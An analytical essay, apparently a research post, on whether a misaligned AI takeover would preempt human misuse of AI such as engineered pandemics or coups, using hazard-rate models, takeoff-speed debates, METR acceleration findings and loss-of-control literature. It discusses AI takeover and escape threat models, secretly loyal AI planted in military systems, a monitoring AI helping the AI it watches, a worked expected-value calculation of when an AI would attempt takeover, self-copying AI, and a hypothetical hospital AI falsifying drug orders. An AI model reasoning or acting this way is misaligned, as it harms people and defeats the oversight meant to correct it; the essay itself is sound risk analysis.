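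Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leader of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, for example in military robots that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the best AI to themselves and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power until nobody could stop them.

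All of these need more than today's surveillance software. The scenarios involve AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and a coup by robot army also requires someone to have built the robots. AI that capable might also be able to take over on its own account, so the worst coups and a misaligned takeover may become possible at around the same time. The argument from the order of capabilities is stronger for cyberattacks, and for governments that already have a firm hold on power and want to make it permanent.

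Secret loyalties complicate the timing because someone could plant them well before using them. An executive might have only a short time between the arrival of AI that can hide a loyalty and AI that can take over, but would not have to finish the coup in that time. If the secretly loyal systems helped design their successors, the plot would advance as fast as the technology.

### The dispute about takeoff speed

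The length of the gap also depends on how quickly AI improves around human level, which people in the field have long debated. They also disagree about what counts as a "fast" or "slow" takeoff. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is moderate in his terms but slow in most current discussion.

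Christiano proposed a test based on the economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He expects a slow takeoff because very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years rather than months. AI would then affect the world more, and sooner, than in a fast takeoff.

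This forecast is a problem for the preemption argument, because very powerful AI would be available for years before any AI could take over, and its users would include criminals, generals and presidents. There might also be more warning shots.

According to the summary table in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Yudkowsky expects no significant changes to the world before AI crosses the critical threshold, while Christiano does expect them. Both expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on the same wiki, suggests that the two may not disagree about the speed of takeoff, only about what the world looks like before it starts. If so, much of their dispute is about the period before takeoff, which is the period that matters for preemption. Christiano also doubts that one project would get far ahead, since its rivals would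 have AI almost as good and could resist.

One reply is that a takeoff can start slowly and still end fast. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose the AI part begins as a thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest stays the same size. After three years it has added about 6% to output. After four and a half years it has added 50%, and in the following year total output doubles. This takeoff fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

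This is a good reason not to infer from calm economic statistics that takeover is far away. But it supports preemption less than it seems to, because misuse need not show up in the statistics either. In the fourth year of this example, a terrorist could use the AI to design a pathogen while it was still a small part of the economy. Terrorists can therefore have several years to act before a takeoff that looks sudden in the economic statistics.

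Before his work on coups, Davidson built a model of AI takeoff that gives a rough idea of how many years might pass between AI making catastrophic misuse possible and AI being able to take over. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the predicted progress as continuous but very fast. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. If misuse became possible at the start of this period and takeover only at the end, the gap would be up to four years, about the length that raises B's chance to 31% in the worked example. The gap would be longer if AI could help with a catastrophic attack before it could do 20% of jobs.

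### Whether a small lead is enough

Another reply accepts that takeoff may be gradual but denies that this makes takeover late. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argued that one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate the world. He reasoned that a thirty-year lead in technology was probably not enough for world domination for most of history, but plausibly was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, the equivalent lead shrinks to between 3 years and about 4 months, and leads of that length are fairly common.

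In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that he had been wrong to assume a project with a three-year lead could keep it while everything accelerated. He compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in time shrinks. The wind represents ideas that everyone can use. If the leading project makes only a tenth of the discoveries it relies on and gets the rest from public research, its lead in years will shrink as research speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

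He still thought such an advantage was possible, for example if a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not agree that a company might. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight the US government if it could take it over through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems had taken over the company first.

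A small lead could therefore let misaligned AI act early even in a slow takeoff. But the people running the leading project would have the same lead, and if the AI obeyed them, they could use it to stage a coup. So this reply strengthens the case that someone or something could seize control early, but it gives no reason to think a misaligned AI would do so first.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

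The best recent evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around fifteen of its staff. It examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research.

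METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought that most of the current acceleration probably came from Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research. So far AI had mostly assisted the researchers rather than working independently, but METR saw signs that this would change soon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings.

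METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a public post that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

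There is also evidence from outside the company. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

These findings make a long, slow takeoff less likely than it looked a few years ago, and they weaken Kokotajlo's objection to his own argument. If a company's progress comes increasingly from AI it does not share, less of its acceleration comes from things that speed up every company. Its lead could then last, unless its rivals' internal AI is speeding them up just as much.

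The effect on preemption is less clear, because faster AI research also shortens the time until misuse. If acceleration doubles both hazards in the worked example, to 0.40 for A and 0.10 for B, B's chance of coming first within ten years is 20%, slightly more than the original 18%. Both catastrophes tend to happen sooner, but the relative odds of misaligned AI or misuse coming first do not change. If only A's hazard doubles, B's chance falls to 11%.

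Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of misuse. Terrorists still have to obtain materials and grow a pathogen, and better software speeds that up only partly. They are also limited to the models they can get, while the strongest ones stay inside the companies. Faster AI progress inside the companies could therefore bring takeover forward by more than it brings forward a terrorist attack. The same gap would not arise with a coup by a company's leaders or by officials with access to its models, because the plotters would be using the more capable systems themselves.

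### When another catastrophe comes first

If an AI takeover could preempt misuse, then a coup, a war or a pandemic could in principle preempt a takeover. Anyone who thinks AI is almost certain to take over within twenty years therefore has to consider what else might happen in that time.

A pandemic would have to be extraordinarily destructive to stop AI development. One that killed a large part of the population might close chip factories and laboratories, but the survivors would still have the published research and much of the hardware. A war could damage AI development more, since the most advanced chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan. But it could also persuade governments to spend more on AI and less on safety. Even a civil war that destroyed every American AI company would leave the Chinese ones, which would have much the same reasons to build superintelligence.

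So the likely effect is delay. In the worked example, A has an 86% chance of happening within ten years if B does not affect it. If B permanently prevented A, that chance would fall to 73%. If B instead stopped all dangerous AI development for three years, after which A's hazard returned to 0.20, the chance would be 83%. A three-year delay might be very valuable if people used it for alignment research, but by itself it would preempt few takeovers.

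A coup is the most plausible exception, because whoever won could forbid everyone else from building AI. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a successful coup would also be evidence of alignment in one respect, because AI systems told to take over a country would have handed power to the person who gave the order instead of keeping it. The risk from misaligned AI would look lower after such a coup, but part of the apparent drop would not be preemption, because the risk had been lower than it seemed all along.

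The commenter nevertheless expects coup attempts to make a takeover more likely. Plotters would have to trust their AI with the means to seize power, and could not easily have people monitor it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. New rulers who had replaced their soldiers and officials with AI would face the same risk for as long as they stayed in office. If B were such a coup and doubled A's hazard from then on, A's chance within ten years would rise from 86% to 90%.

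## Whether anyone would be left able to misuse AI or seize power

Even if misaligned AI causes the first catastrophe, that catastrophe preempts the others only if it is terminal, meaning that it leaves no one able to misuse AI or seize power. The death toll is a poor guide to this. A disaster that killed a billion people would leave about seven billion alive, including terrorists, generals and AI company staff. But an AI could leave no one able to stage a coup by taking control of every army, laboratory and data centre, even if it hurt nobody.

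Whether anyone could still misuse AI or seize power depends on what they are trying to do. Somebody planning a pandemic attack needs a capable AI model, laboratory equipment and some months without interference. A general planning a coup needs AI systems that obey him and can overpower or replace the army. To make his rule last, he must also keep control of those systems and stop rivals from getting better ones.

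### Four cases

Extinction makes all three plans impossible, and a total takeover that most people survive nearly does. No coup could succeed, because no force under human command could beat the AI systems, and nobody could rule for long against their wishes. A pandemic attack is harder to rule out. The AI would have a strong reason to stop the survivors from building a rival AI, but less reason to stop them from killing one another with a disease that machines cannot catch.

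*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contains two examples of people causing a catastrophe after a total takeover. In one, the AI grants any wish that fits within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for its death. In the other, the AI copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves the copies alone, and the first people to master the simulation become its permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how an AI's slight concern for people could go wrong, and do not predict either. But the examples show that a total takeover is terminal only if the AI also keeps dangerous tools away from any survivors.

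If misaligned AI systems seized the government and army of a single country, nobody there could stage a coup, but people in other countries still could, and a pathogen released abroad could cross the border. If the systems seized one sector, such as the world's electricity grids, all three plans might become harder, but humans would still control armies, laboratories and political offices.

A single failed deployment changes even less. For example, a hospital company's AI might falsify drug orders to meet a savings target and kill thousands of patients before anyone switched it off. Terrorists and would-be dictators would still be as able to misuse AI or seize power as they were before.

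| Misalignment catastrophe | Pandemic attack | Coup | Lasting autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Total disempowerment with survivors | Possible only if the AI leaves people the means | Impossible | Impossible, except perhaps in a place the AI ignores |
| Loss of control in one country or sector | Possible | Possible, at least elsewhere | Possible, at least elsewhere |
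| One failed deployment | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An event can also be terminal for one pathway but not for another. If misaligned systems took over every large data centre and refused all human orders, but otherwise left people alone, nobody could use the most capable AI to stage a coup. A terrorist could still run a smaller model on a few computers of his own, and might get enough help from it to make a pathogen. If misaligned systems instead took over the world's biological laboratories, nobody could make a pathogen, but someone could still use AI to stage a coup.

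The worked example therefore needs a separate calculation for each pathway. If coups and pandemic attacks each have B's hazard of 0.05 a year, and the misalignment catastrophe is terminal only for coups, the chance within ten years is 18% for a coup and 39% for a pandemic attack, each considered on its own.

### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

People who take misalignment seriously disagree widely about how many people an AI takeover would kill. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Both figures assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

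The largest danger in Greenblatt's account is industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that the delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI might accept that loss if it cared about people even slightly, or if it didn't care but expected a reward from someone who did, such as an alien civilisation it might meet later.

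Greenblatt puts the chance that such a slight motivation exists and is enough at around 70%. After some adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 5% for AIs that kill everyone to win or keep power, and 4% for AIs that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to about 35%.

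Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare people just because doing so would use few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compares the sunlight that Earth needs to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't. The book's website adds that an AI would have to care about people in just the right way. Its other preferences would probably distort a slight preference for preserving humans, and it might edit people into something it liked better.

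A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI with a mild preference for keeping Earth might prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he means an AI willing to give up a small *fraction* of what it has, however much that turns out to be. He thinks caring in this way is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter, on Redwood Research's site, accepted the structure of his argument but could not put more than a 10 to 15% chance on AIs caring even a little.

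Soares gives a different reason to expect deaths, which does not depend on what the AI cares about. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argues that killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a competing superintelligence. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano says he thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

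Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone matters much less for preemption than for the death toll. In Soares's argument, the AI could kill people who might threaten it or control them so tightly that they cannot. Either would prevent a coup and would probably keep the best AI out of terrorists' hands. Greenblatt likewise expects the survivors of a takeover to be powerless. Treating his 25% chance of extinction as the chance that a takeover is terminal would put the chance of B within ten years at 32%, but it stays at 18% if the survivors cannot cause B either.

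A takeover attempt that kills more people can also leave more people able to misuse AI or seize power. Greenblatt thinks that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because it would be harder for them to ensure victory any other way. Weaker AIs are also more likely to lose, or to win only part of the world. A war against misaligned AI that killed three billion people could therefore leave more potential terrorists and dictators than a bloodless takeover would.

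### When an AI would try to take everything

Greenblatt's estimates apply only after AIs have taken over. Whether an AI would try to take over the world or settle for less depends on its options. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a framework for this choice in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). To seek power, an AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must consider plans for gaining power. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Carlsmith thinks companies are likely to build AI like this, because a good artificial employee would need most of the same abilities.

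Even then, seeking power has to be worth it to the AI. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. Her choice depends on that chance and on four attitudes:

- *Satisfaction*: how much she likes the life she would have if she stayed honest.
- *Ambition*: how much she wants $10 million and a life on the run.
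- *Inhibition*: how much she minds the lying and stealing it would take.
- *Failure aversion*: how much she wants to avoid getting caught.

Some invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose an AI values continued obedient work at 60, control of the world at 100, and getting caught and shut down at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the necessary lying and killing would reduce the value of winning to 80, the chance has to be above 75%.

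Suppose the same AI also has a 90% chance of quietly gaining control of one large cloud-computing company. It values that control at 75 and has no inhibition about taking it, so the attempt has an expected value of 67.5, which is better than staying obedient. If its chance of taking over the world is only 50%, it should choose the company. People outside the company could then still cause any of the other catastrophes.

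A failed AI takeover would still leave survivors able to misuse AI. An AI that tried to take over the world with a 75% chance of success would fail a quarter of the time, though it might kill millions before people stopped it.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover avoids these calculations by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have almost no risk of failure and could choose a route that doesn't violate its inhibitions, so even a slight benefit from ruling the world would be enough to motivate a takeover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that is asked to make one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Carlsmith points out that this plan would be less appealing if it carried even a 1% chance that people would shut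 the AI down and destroy the paperclip.

The assumption that a misaligned AI could easily take over the world supports the preemption argument in two ways. Such an AI has more reason to try, and it can probably stop anyone else from acting afterwards. If takeover is difficult, the AI is less likely to try and less likely to be able to stop others. So an estimate that misaligned AI will probably cause a catastrophe may include many catastrophes that are not terminal, unless it assumes an AI this powerful.

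### Several AIs, and AIs that bargain

Carlsmith expects that by the time the first superintelligence arrives, its developer will already have slightly weaker AIs working on security and watching for signs of rebellion, and rival projects will have powerful AIs of their own. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over alone after a very fast takeoff. If it couldn't, rogue AIs might end up controlling only part of civilisation, a possibility he mentions in another essay in the same series.

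Obedient AIs would make such a partial outcome more likely, since people could use them to resist the rogue ones. But the same AIs would also obey orders to design a pathogen or overthrow a government, unless their developers had trained them to refuse.

Having several AIs does not guarantee a balance of power, however. Carlsmith compares the situation to the rise of humans, who became the dominant species even though no single group coordinated the takeover and people still fight one another. Rogue AIs could likewise compete among themselves and still end up with all the power between them. An AI assigned to monitor another might help it instead, or each might separately stop obeying humans.

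How often this happens depends partly on whether the AIs tend to be misaligned in the same cases. Suppose three companies each have an equally capable AI with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, there is a 75% chance of a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs. If all three companies use the same training method, and it works either for all of them or for none, a mixture is impossible. Carlsmith thinks some correlation is plausible even across companies, because they train their AIs in similar ways.

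More rogue AIs could also mean more deaths. Greenblatt argues that having more of them makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. An AI competing with many others for power might start a pandemic that would be of no use to an AI already securely in power.

An AI might also choose to trade rather than try to seize power. Commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett argued that war uses up resources and is risky, even for an AI with goals quite unlike ours. Such an AI could get rich by selling its work and buy what it wants, without giving people and other AIs a reason to fight it. He also doubts that AIs would unite against humans, and thinks a future world war would more likely be fought between alliances that each include both people and AIs.

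Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants to make bargaining more attractive to AIs. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposes training them to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. In Carlsmith's terms, these measures would increase both satisfaction and failure aversion.

Others in the discussion were less hopeful. One commenter thought a misaligned AI would place almost no value on the best peaceful alternative, since its goals would barely overlap with ours, and would choose plans that look harmless while improving its position. Another argued that a takeover need not be violent, because AIs could bribe politicians to legalise the heat pollution from self-replicating factories, which would then boil the oceans. Barnett replied that he would count this as violent and unlawful, and that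 his argument does not cover a peaceful, lawful transfer of control.

If bargaining leaves people with a good life and a real share of power, there may have been no misalignment catastrophe, and A's hazard should be lower. If they lose most of what they have but keep some governments, armies and computers, there has been a catastrophe, but those who control what remains can still misuse AI or seize power.

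### What partial outcomes do to the numbers

Let q be the share of misalignment catastrophes that are terminal. Suppose that the rest leave B's hazard unchanged, and that further misalignment catastrophes can follow them. Only the terminal ones prevent B, so the formula becomes

P(B within T) = b/(qa+b) × (1 − e^(−(qa+b)T)).

| Share of misalignment catastrophes that are terminal | Chance of B within ten years |
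|---|---|
| All | 18% |
| Three quarters | 22% |
| Half | 26% |
| A quarter | 32% |
| None | 39% |

If half of misalignment catastrophes are terminal, B is as likely as it would be if alignment research had halved A's hazard. If only one misalignment catastrophe can ever happen, B's chance is slightly higher, at 29%, because after a non-terminal one, no later takeover can prevent B.

This seems to weaken the argument from a 90% estimate much more. If someone is 90% sure that a misalignment catastrophe will come first, but only half of such catastrophes are terminal, they can be only 45% sure that the first catastrophe will rule out B. B could happen in all the other cases, so its maximum probability rises from 10% to 55%.

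B's actual chance can be well below this ceiling, though. If A's hazard is 0.48 a year, which gives it a 90% chance of coming first, B's chance rises only from 9% to 16% when only half of misalignment catastrophes are terminal. But anyone who uses the 90% estimate to dismiss misuse also has to estimate how likely misuse is in the remaining cases, which the original argument did not require.

Someone who expects superintelligence soon can reply that partial outcomes would not last. An AI that controls one country today could use its computers and factories to build a more capable successor, which could take the rest. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks people may be able to avoid having an AI that can take over alone, but only with the help of other powerful AIs. If development continues, it will be much harder to avoid a situation in which those AIs, together or separately, could disempower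 everyone.

How much preemption this reply restores depends on how long the partial stage lasts. If every misalignment catastrophe starts as partial and later becomes terminal, the formula for a delayed takeover applies. A three-month stage restores almost full preemption, but a two-year stage leaves B's chance at 25%, nearly as high as if half of all misalignment catastrophes never became terminal.

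The conflict between a rogue AI and the AIs that still obey people will be short if the rogue AI improves much faster. If the obedient AIs keep pace, the two sides could hold each other off for years. The people commanding the obedient AIs would then have increasingly powerful systems and a wartime reason to use them with few restrictions.

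## Whether people could regain control

A takeover can be terminal while it lasts and still not be irreversible. If a misaligned AI held complete control for four years and then lost it, nobody could cause another catastrophe during those years, but afterwards terrorists and would-be dictators could try again. The takeover would have delayed the other pathways without preventing them.

Researchers usually call such events *loss of control*, and they disagree about whether it has to be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI models does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The playbook distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great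 cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent, as in human extinction. Only strict loss of control can rule out misuse and power concentration for good, so a forecast that includes bounded loss of control overstates how much preemption to expect.

### A model with three states

The misalignment catastrophe in the worked example was permanent, but here it is a takeover that people can reverse. The world is in one of three states: people are in control, AI is in control, or the other catastrophe, B, has happened. While people are in control, AI takes over at a rate of a = 0.20 per year and B happens at b = 0.05 per year. While AI is in control, B cannot happen, and control returns to people at r = 0.25 per year, so a takeover lasts four years on average.

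Let h be the chance that people are in control at a given time, and m the chance that AI is. Their rates of change are

h′ = −(a+b)h + rm

m′ = ah − rm.

At the start, h is 1 and m is 0. The sum h + m is the chance that B has not happened yet. The standard solution for a pair of equations like this is a sum of two declining exponentials, whose rates of decline solve x² − (a+b+r)x + br = 0. With these numbers the rates are 0.0264 and 0.474 a year. The sum starts at 1 and at first falls by 0.05 a year, which fixes the weights:

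h + m = 0.947e^(−0.0264t) + 0.053e^(−0.474t).

After ten years this comes to 0.73, so B's chance is 27%. Both terms shrink towards zero over time, so B's chance approaches 100%. If control never returned, B's chance would be 18% after ten years and would never exceed 20%.

This is because a takeover delays B only for as long as the takeover lasts. People have to be in control for a total of 20 years, on average, before B happens. Four takeovers of about four years each would interrupt those years, so B would arrive after 36 years on average instead of 20.

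| Average length of a takeover | B within 10 years | B within 100 years | B ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover possible | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 year | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 years | 27% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 years | 19% | 43% | 100% |
| Permanent | 18% | 20% | 20% |

How long a takeover must last to justify neglecting misuse depends on the period someone has in mind. A fifty-year takeover is nearly as good a reason as a permanent one for someone deciding what to work on over the next ten years, but a much weaker reason for someone who cares about the next few centuries.

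Assuming that hazards stay constant is a simplification. People who had just escaped an AI takeover might ban advanced AI, or they might inherit the AI's inventions and become more dangerous to one another. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) doubts that a civilisation could keep collapsing and recovering indefinitely, partly because conditions vary and survivors try to learn from their predecessors.

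A constant r also implies that every takeover eventually ends, which people dispute. Suppose instead that the AI strengthens its hold, so that its hazard of losing control starts at 0.25 a year and halves every year. About 70% of takeovers would then be permanent, and B would have a 26% chance of ever happening, not far above the 20% if every takeover were permanent. Much of the case for permanence depends on the idea that an AI would entrench itself in this way.

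### Why a takeover might be permanent

Once an AI can reliably copy itself to new computers, switching off a server no longer gets rid of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a possible "point of no return" for human oversight. The argument does not assume superintelligence. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a set of research priorities from July 2026, reports that some AI agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, though it judged AI then not yet capable enough for a loss of control. But an AI can be very hard to delete without controlling anything, as is true of old computer worms that still circulate. Copying would make a takeover harder for people to end, but the AI would need other abilities to achieve one.

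MIRI's argument assumes a superintelligent AI, which would hide or make itself indispensable until it could strike decisively. It could also prepare many takeover plans at once, and only one would have to work. The same strategic skill would presumably help it stay in power, because a resistance movement would need a plan that the AI had not foreseen. This is convincing if the AI is as far ahead of people in strategy as chess programs are in chess. If it is only about as good as a competent general staff, resistance could succeed, as it sometimes has against well-led armies.

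A superintelligence that removed everyone who could build a rival, as Soares and MIRI expect, would also be harder to overthrow. To do this, the AI would need not only intelligence but also physical control of chip factories and data centres everywhere, or the means to destroy them.

Finally, an AI might outlast people. Many dictatorships have ended or softened after the dictator died, but software does not age. Bostrom notes that minds running on computers could have unlimited life spans. An AI would not have to be superintelligent to benefit from this, but it would need something to repair its hardware for centuries, and its goals would have to survive many rounds of upgrades. If its goals changed, the world would have a different misaligned ruler, and people would regain control only if that ruler gave it back.

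### Grounds for doubt

Repairs would be a serious problem for any AI that takes over soon. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies as things an AI operating worldwide would depend on. While people still run most of these, they can cut the AI off. This could apply even to a superintelligence in its first months, since it would still need a power supply.

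The most drastic response Gruetzemacher considers is cutting off the AI with an emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Dormant copies of the AI might survive and restart when power returned. MIRI adds that AI is likely to become more integrated into the economy over time, so shutting it down will become more disruptive. People might still be able to reverse a takeover but decide against it because they fear the harm a shutdown would cause.

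Whether people could regain control therefore depends largely on how quickly an AI could do without human workers. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers an AI that builds its own industry in space. This would be a massive project with today's technology, and even with much better robots the paper's timescale is roughly decades to a century, with the AI depending less on people as it progressed. An AI that stayed on Earth would presumably need less time, because it could take over existing mines and factories. On the paper's timescale, people might have decades to reverse a takeover, but they would have almost no time if MIRI is right that self-replicating machinery could ruin Earth within months.

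Recovery also depends on whether the AI resists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems get around or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors. Control is much harder to regain from an AI that seeks power. Where people have handed over decisions to an AI that doesn't resist, the main obstacles may be habit, cost and lost skills.

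Conflict among AIs could end a takeover too, if several have similar abilities. But it would return control to people only if an AI that obeys them won, or if the AIs damaged one another so badly that people could step in. Like the partial takeovers discussed earlier, such a conflict would probably leave some people able to cause other catastrophes while it lasted.

An AI could also be capable enough to seize power but too flawed to keep it. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model that escapes from its developer because it considers designing a successor too risky. To design one safely, it would have to solve its own alignment problem by making sure that the more capable AI shared its goals. Until then, it might stay at roughly human level and make mistakes that people could exploit. This argument no longer holds once an AI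 can improve itself without changing its goals.

People would not necessarily regain control if an AI government failed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. If AI had run the farms and power stations for thirty years and then stopped working, survivors might be free but unable to feed themselves. They would also find it hard to misuse AI, so such a collapse could prevent B long after the takeover had ended.

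Finally, somebody might intervene from outside. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue one. A Vox article about this work explains that an AI spread across many servers might leave people no choice but to shut down large parts of the internet. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete shutdown particularly difficult. Governments would also have to agree on what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

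These options assume that the AI, even if superintelligent, has not yet disarmed every government. Anyone still able to shut down the internet or use nuclear weapons was never fully under the AI's control, and might have been able to seize power or start a pandemic in the meantime. If outside intervention is possible, the takeover was probably not terminal.

A superintelligence with its own factories would probably keep control permanently, but it is doubtful that an AI near human level that relies on human workers could. This creates a tension in the preemption argument. Misaligned AI is more likely to strike before terrorists and dictators do if fairly weak AI can take over, but weak AI is also more likely to lose control again. A proponent can answer that the AI would use its time in power to become stronger. Permanence depends more on whether it could do that quickly and without losing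 its own goals than on how firmly it held power at first.

Gruetzemacher recommends measures such as human-controlled shutdown switches for energy infrastructure, which could make some takeovers extremely costly to reverse rather than impossible. In the three-state model, making takeovers reversible raises B's chance within ten years from 18% to 27%, because people are in control for longer. But some of these defences might also work against human attackers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop bad actors, rogue states and AI companies from using an obedient one to take over. If the measures also halved B's hazard, B's chance would be 15%, lower than the 18% when takeovers are permanent.

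### The point of no return

Like a pandemic, a takeover can have a point of no return well before anyone sees the catastrophe. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that people who want to reduce AI risk should plan around this point, which he defines as the day they can no longer reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI rules the world. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and others will soon release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In a third, AI propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously, although AI is not yet good at much else.

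Kokotajlo defines the point of no return relative to a particular group of people, so it can come at different times for different groups. AI safety researchers might have lost all influence while a president could still order the data centres to close. He also accepts that a group may lose its influence gradually over several years rather than on a single day.

In the earlier case, nobody can prevent a takeover after year 2, but the misaligned AI systems wait until year 6 to act. A general could still use obedient AI systems to seize power in year 3 and jail or kill his opponents. The misaligned systems would then take over from him in year 6, so his coup would not decide who controlled the future. If he could stop the takeover, for instance by destroying every advanced chip, then year 2 was not the point of no return, and his coup might preempt the takeover.

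Whether the misaligned AI preempted the power concentration catastrophe depends on whether that means the coup or a lasting autocracy. The AI preempted a lasting autocracy if the general's regime would otherwise have survived, but it did not prevent the coup, which happened three years earlier, or the general's killings. Someone who cares only about the distant future could reasonably treat any coup after year 2 as unimportant. That judgement about what matters does not change the probability of a coup, which is still 18% over the four years before the AI acts.

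### Permanent dictatorship

People who rank risks by their effect on the distant future usually use the concept of *existential catastrophe*. Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia". A permanent dictatorship could therefore qualify, but a takeover that people reversed after four years normally would not, even if it killed a billion people.

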